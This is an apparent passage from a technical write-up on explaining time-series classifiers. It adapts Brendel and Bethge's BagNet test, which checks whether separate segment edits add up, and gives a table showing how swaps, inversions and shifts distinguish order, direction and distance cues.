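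Even when a segment-scoring model imitates a larger classifier well, the classifier may still use long-range information that the task doesn't require. BagNet's accuracy shows how well a model can do a task with only small local features, and Brendel and Bethge suggest using it to set a lower bound on achievable performance at each patch size. Ignoring long-range information isn't always a weakness. *Video BagNet* (2023) applies the same restriction to the time axis of video and finds that short temporal receptive fields make the recognition of long activities more robust.

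### Testing whether separate changes add up

Brendel and Bethge's most useful test here measures whether distant parts of the input interact. They replaced every second square in every second row of a picture with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In BagNet, the separate changes to the logit add up to the combined change whenever the squares are far enough apart. For other networks, they measured how closely the sum of the separate changes correlated with the combined change. VGG-16 had few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks had stronger ones.

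The test carries over easily to a time-series classifier:

1. Cut the series into segments of $l$ steps and choose every second one, so that the chosen segments are $l$ steps apart.
2. Replace each chosen segment $i$ separately and record the drop in the logit, $d_i$. Each replacement starts from the original series.
3. Replace all the chosen segments at once and record the drop $d_{\text{all}}$.
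4. Compare $d_{\text{all}}$ with $\sum_i d_i$ over many test series, and repeat with other values of $l$ and other replacement values.

With three chosen segments, a series of 50 steps with $l=10$ needs five calls to the classifier, including one for the original. Logits are better than probabilities here, because softmax makes the combined drop differ from the sum of the separate drops even when the effects on the logits are perfectly additive. The correlation should be accompanied by the ratio or a scatter plot, because it would be perfect even if the combined drop were always exactly half the sum of the separate drops.

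The distance between segments also affects the result. In an InceptionTime network with a receptive field of 235 steps, two segments 10 steps apart can interact inside the network even though its last layer only adds up its inputs. Interactions that persist when the gap is wider than the receptive field would need another source, such as normalisation over the whole series. A classifier with independent terms, such as a strictly linear version of TimeSliver, would be a good control, since the effects of changing two segments separately should sum to the effect of changing both at any distance longer than a segment.

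No one seems to have published results of this test on a time-series classifier. It would take little compute to run on the networks that researchers already use for the UCR datasets, and it would show how much a list of separate segment scores leaves out.

A classifier can pass this test and still depend on order. The one in the five-slot example would pass, since it adds up independent contributions, but it still distinguishes A before B from B before A because each contribution depends on position. The swap test would detect this.

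### Where the evidence is and what it means

Suppose a classifier labels a motor recording "faulty", and removing segments shows that it needs two bumps, a tall one followed by a wide one. The overlay marks both. The classifier might have used their order, their matching directions or the short distance between them. Different changes to the signal would flip the label in each case:

| What the classifier uses | Swap the bumps | Turn the wide bump upside down | Move the wide bump farther away |
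|---|---|---|---|
| The tall bump comes first | Label changes | No change | No change |
| Both bumps point the same way | No change | Label changes | No change |
| The bumps are close together | No change | No change | Label changes |

The overlay correctly shows where the evidence is in all three cases, but an engineer would look for a different fault in each. The edits can distinguish the cases if they leave the rest of the recording realistic. But they only test explanations that someone has already thought of, and several may apply to a real classifier at once.
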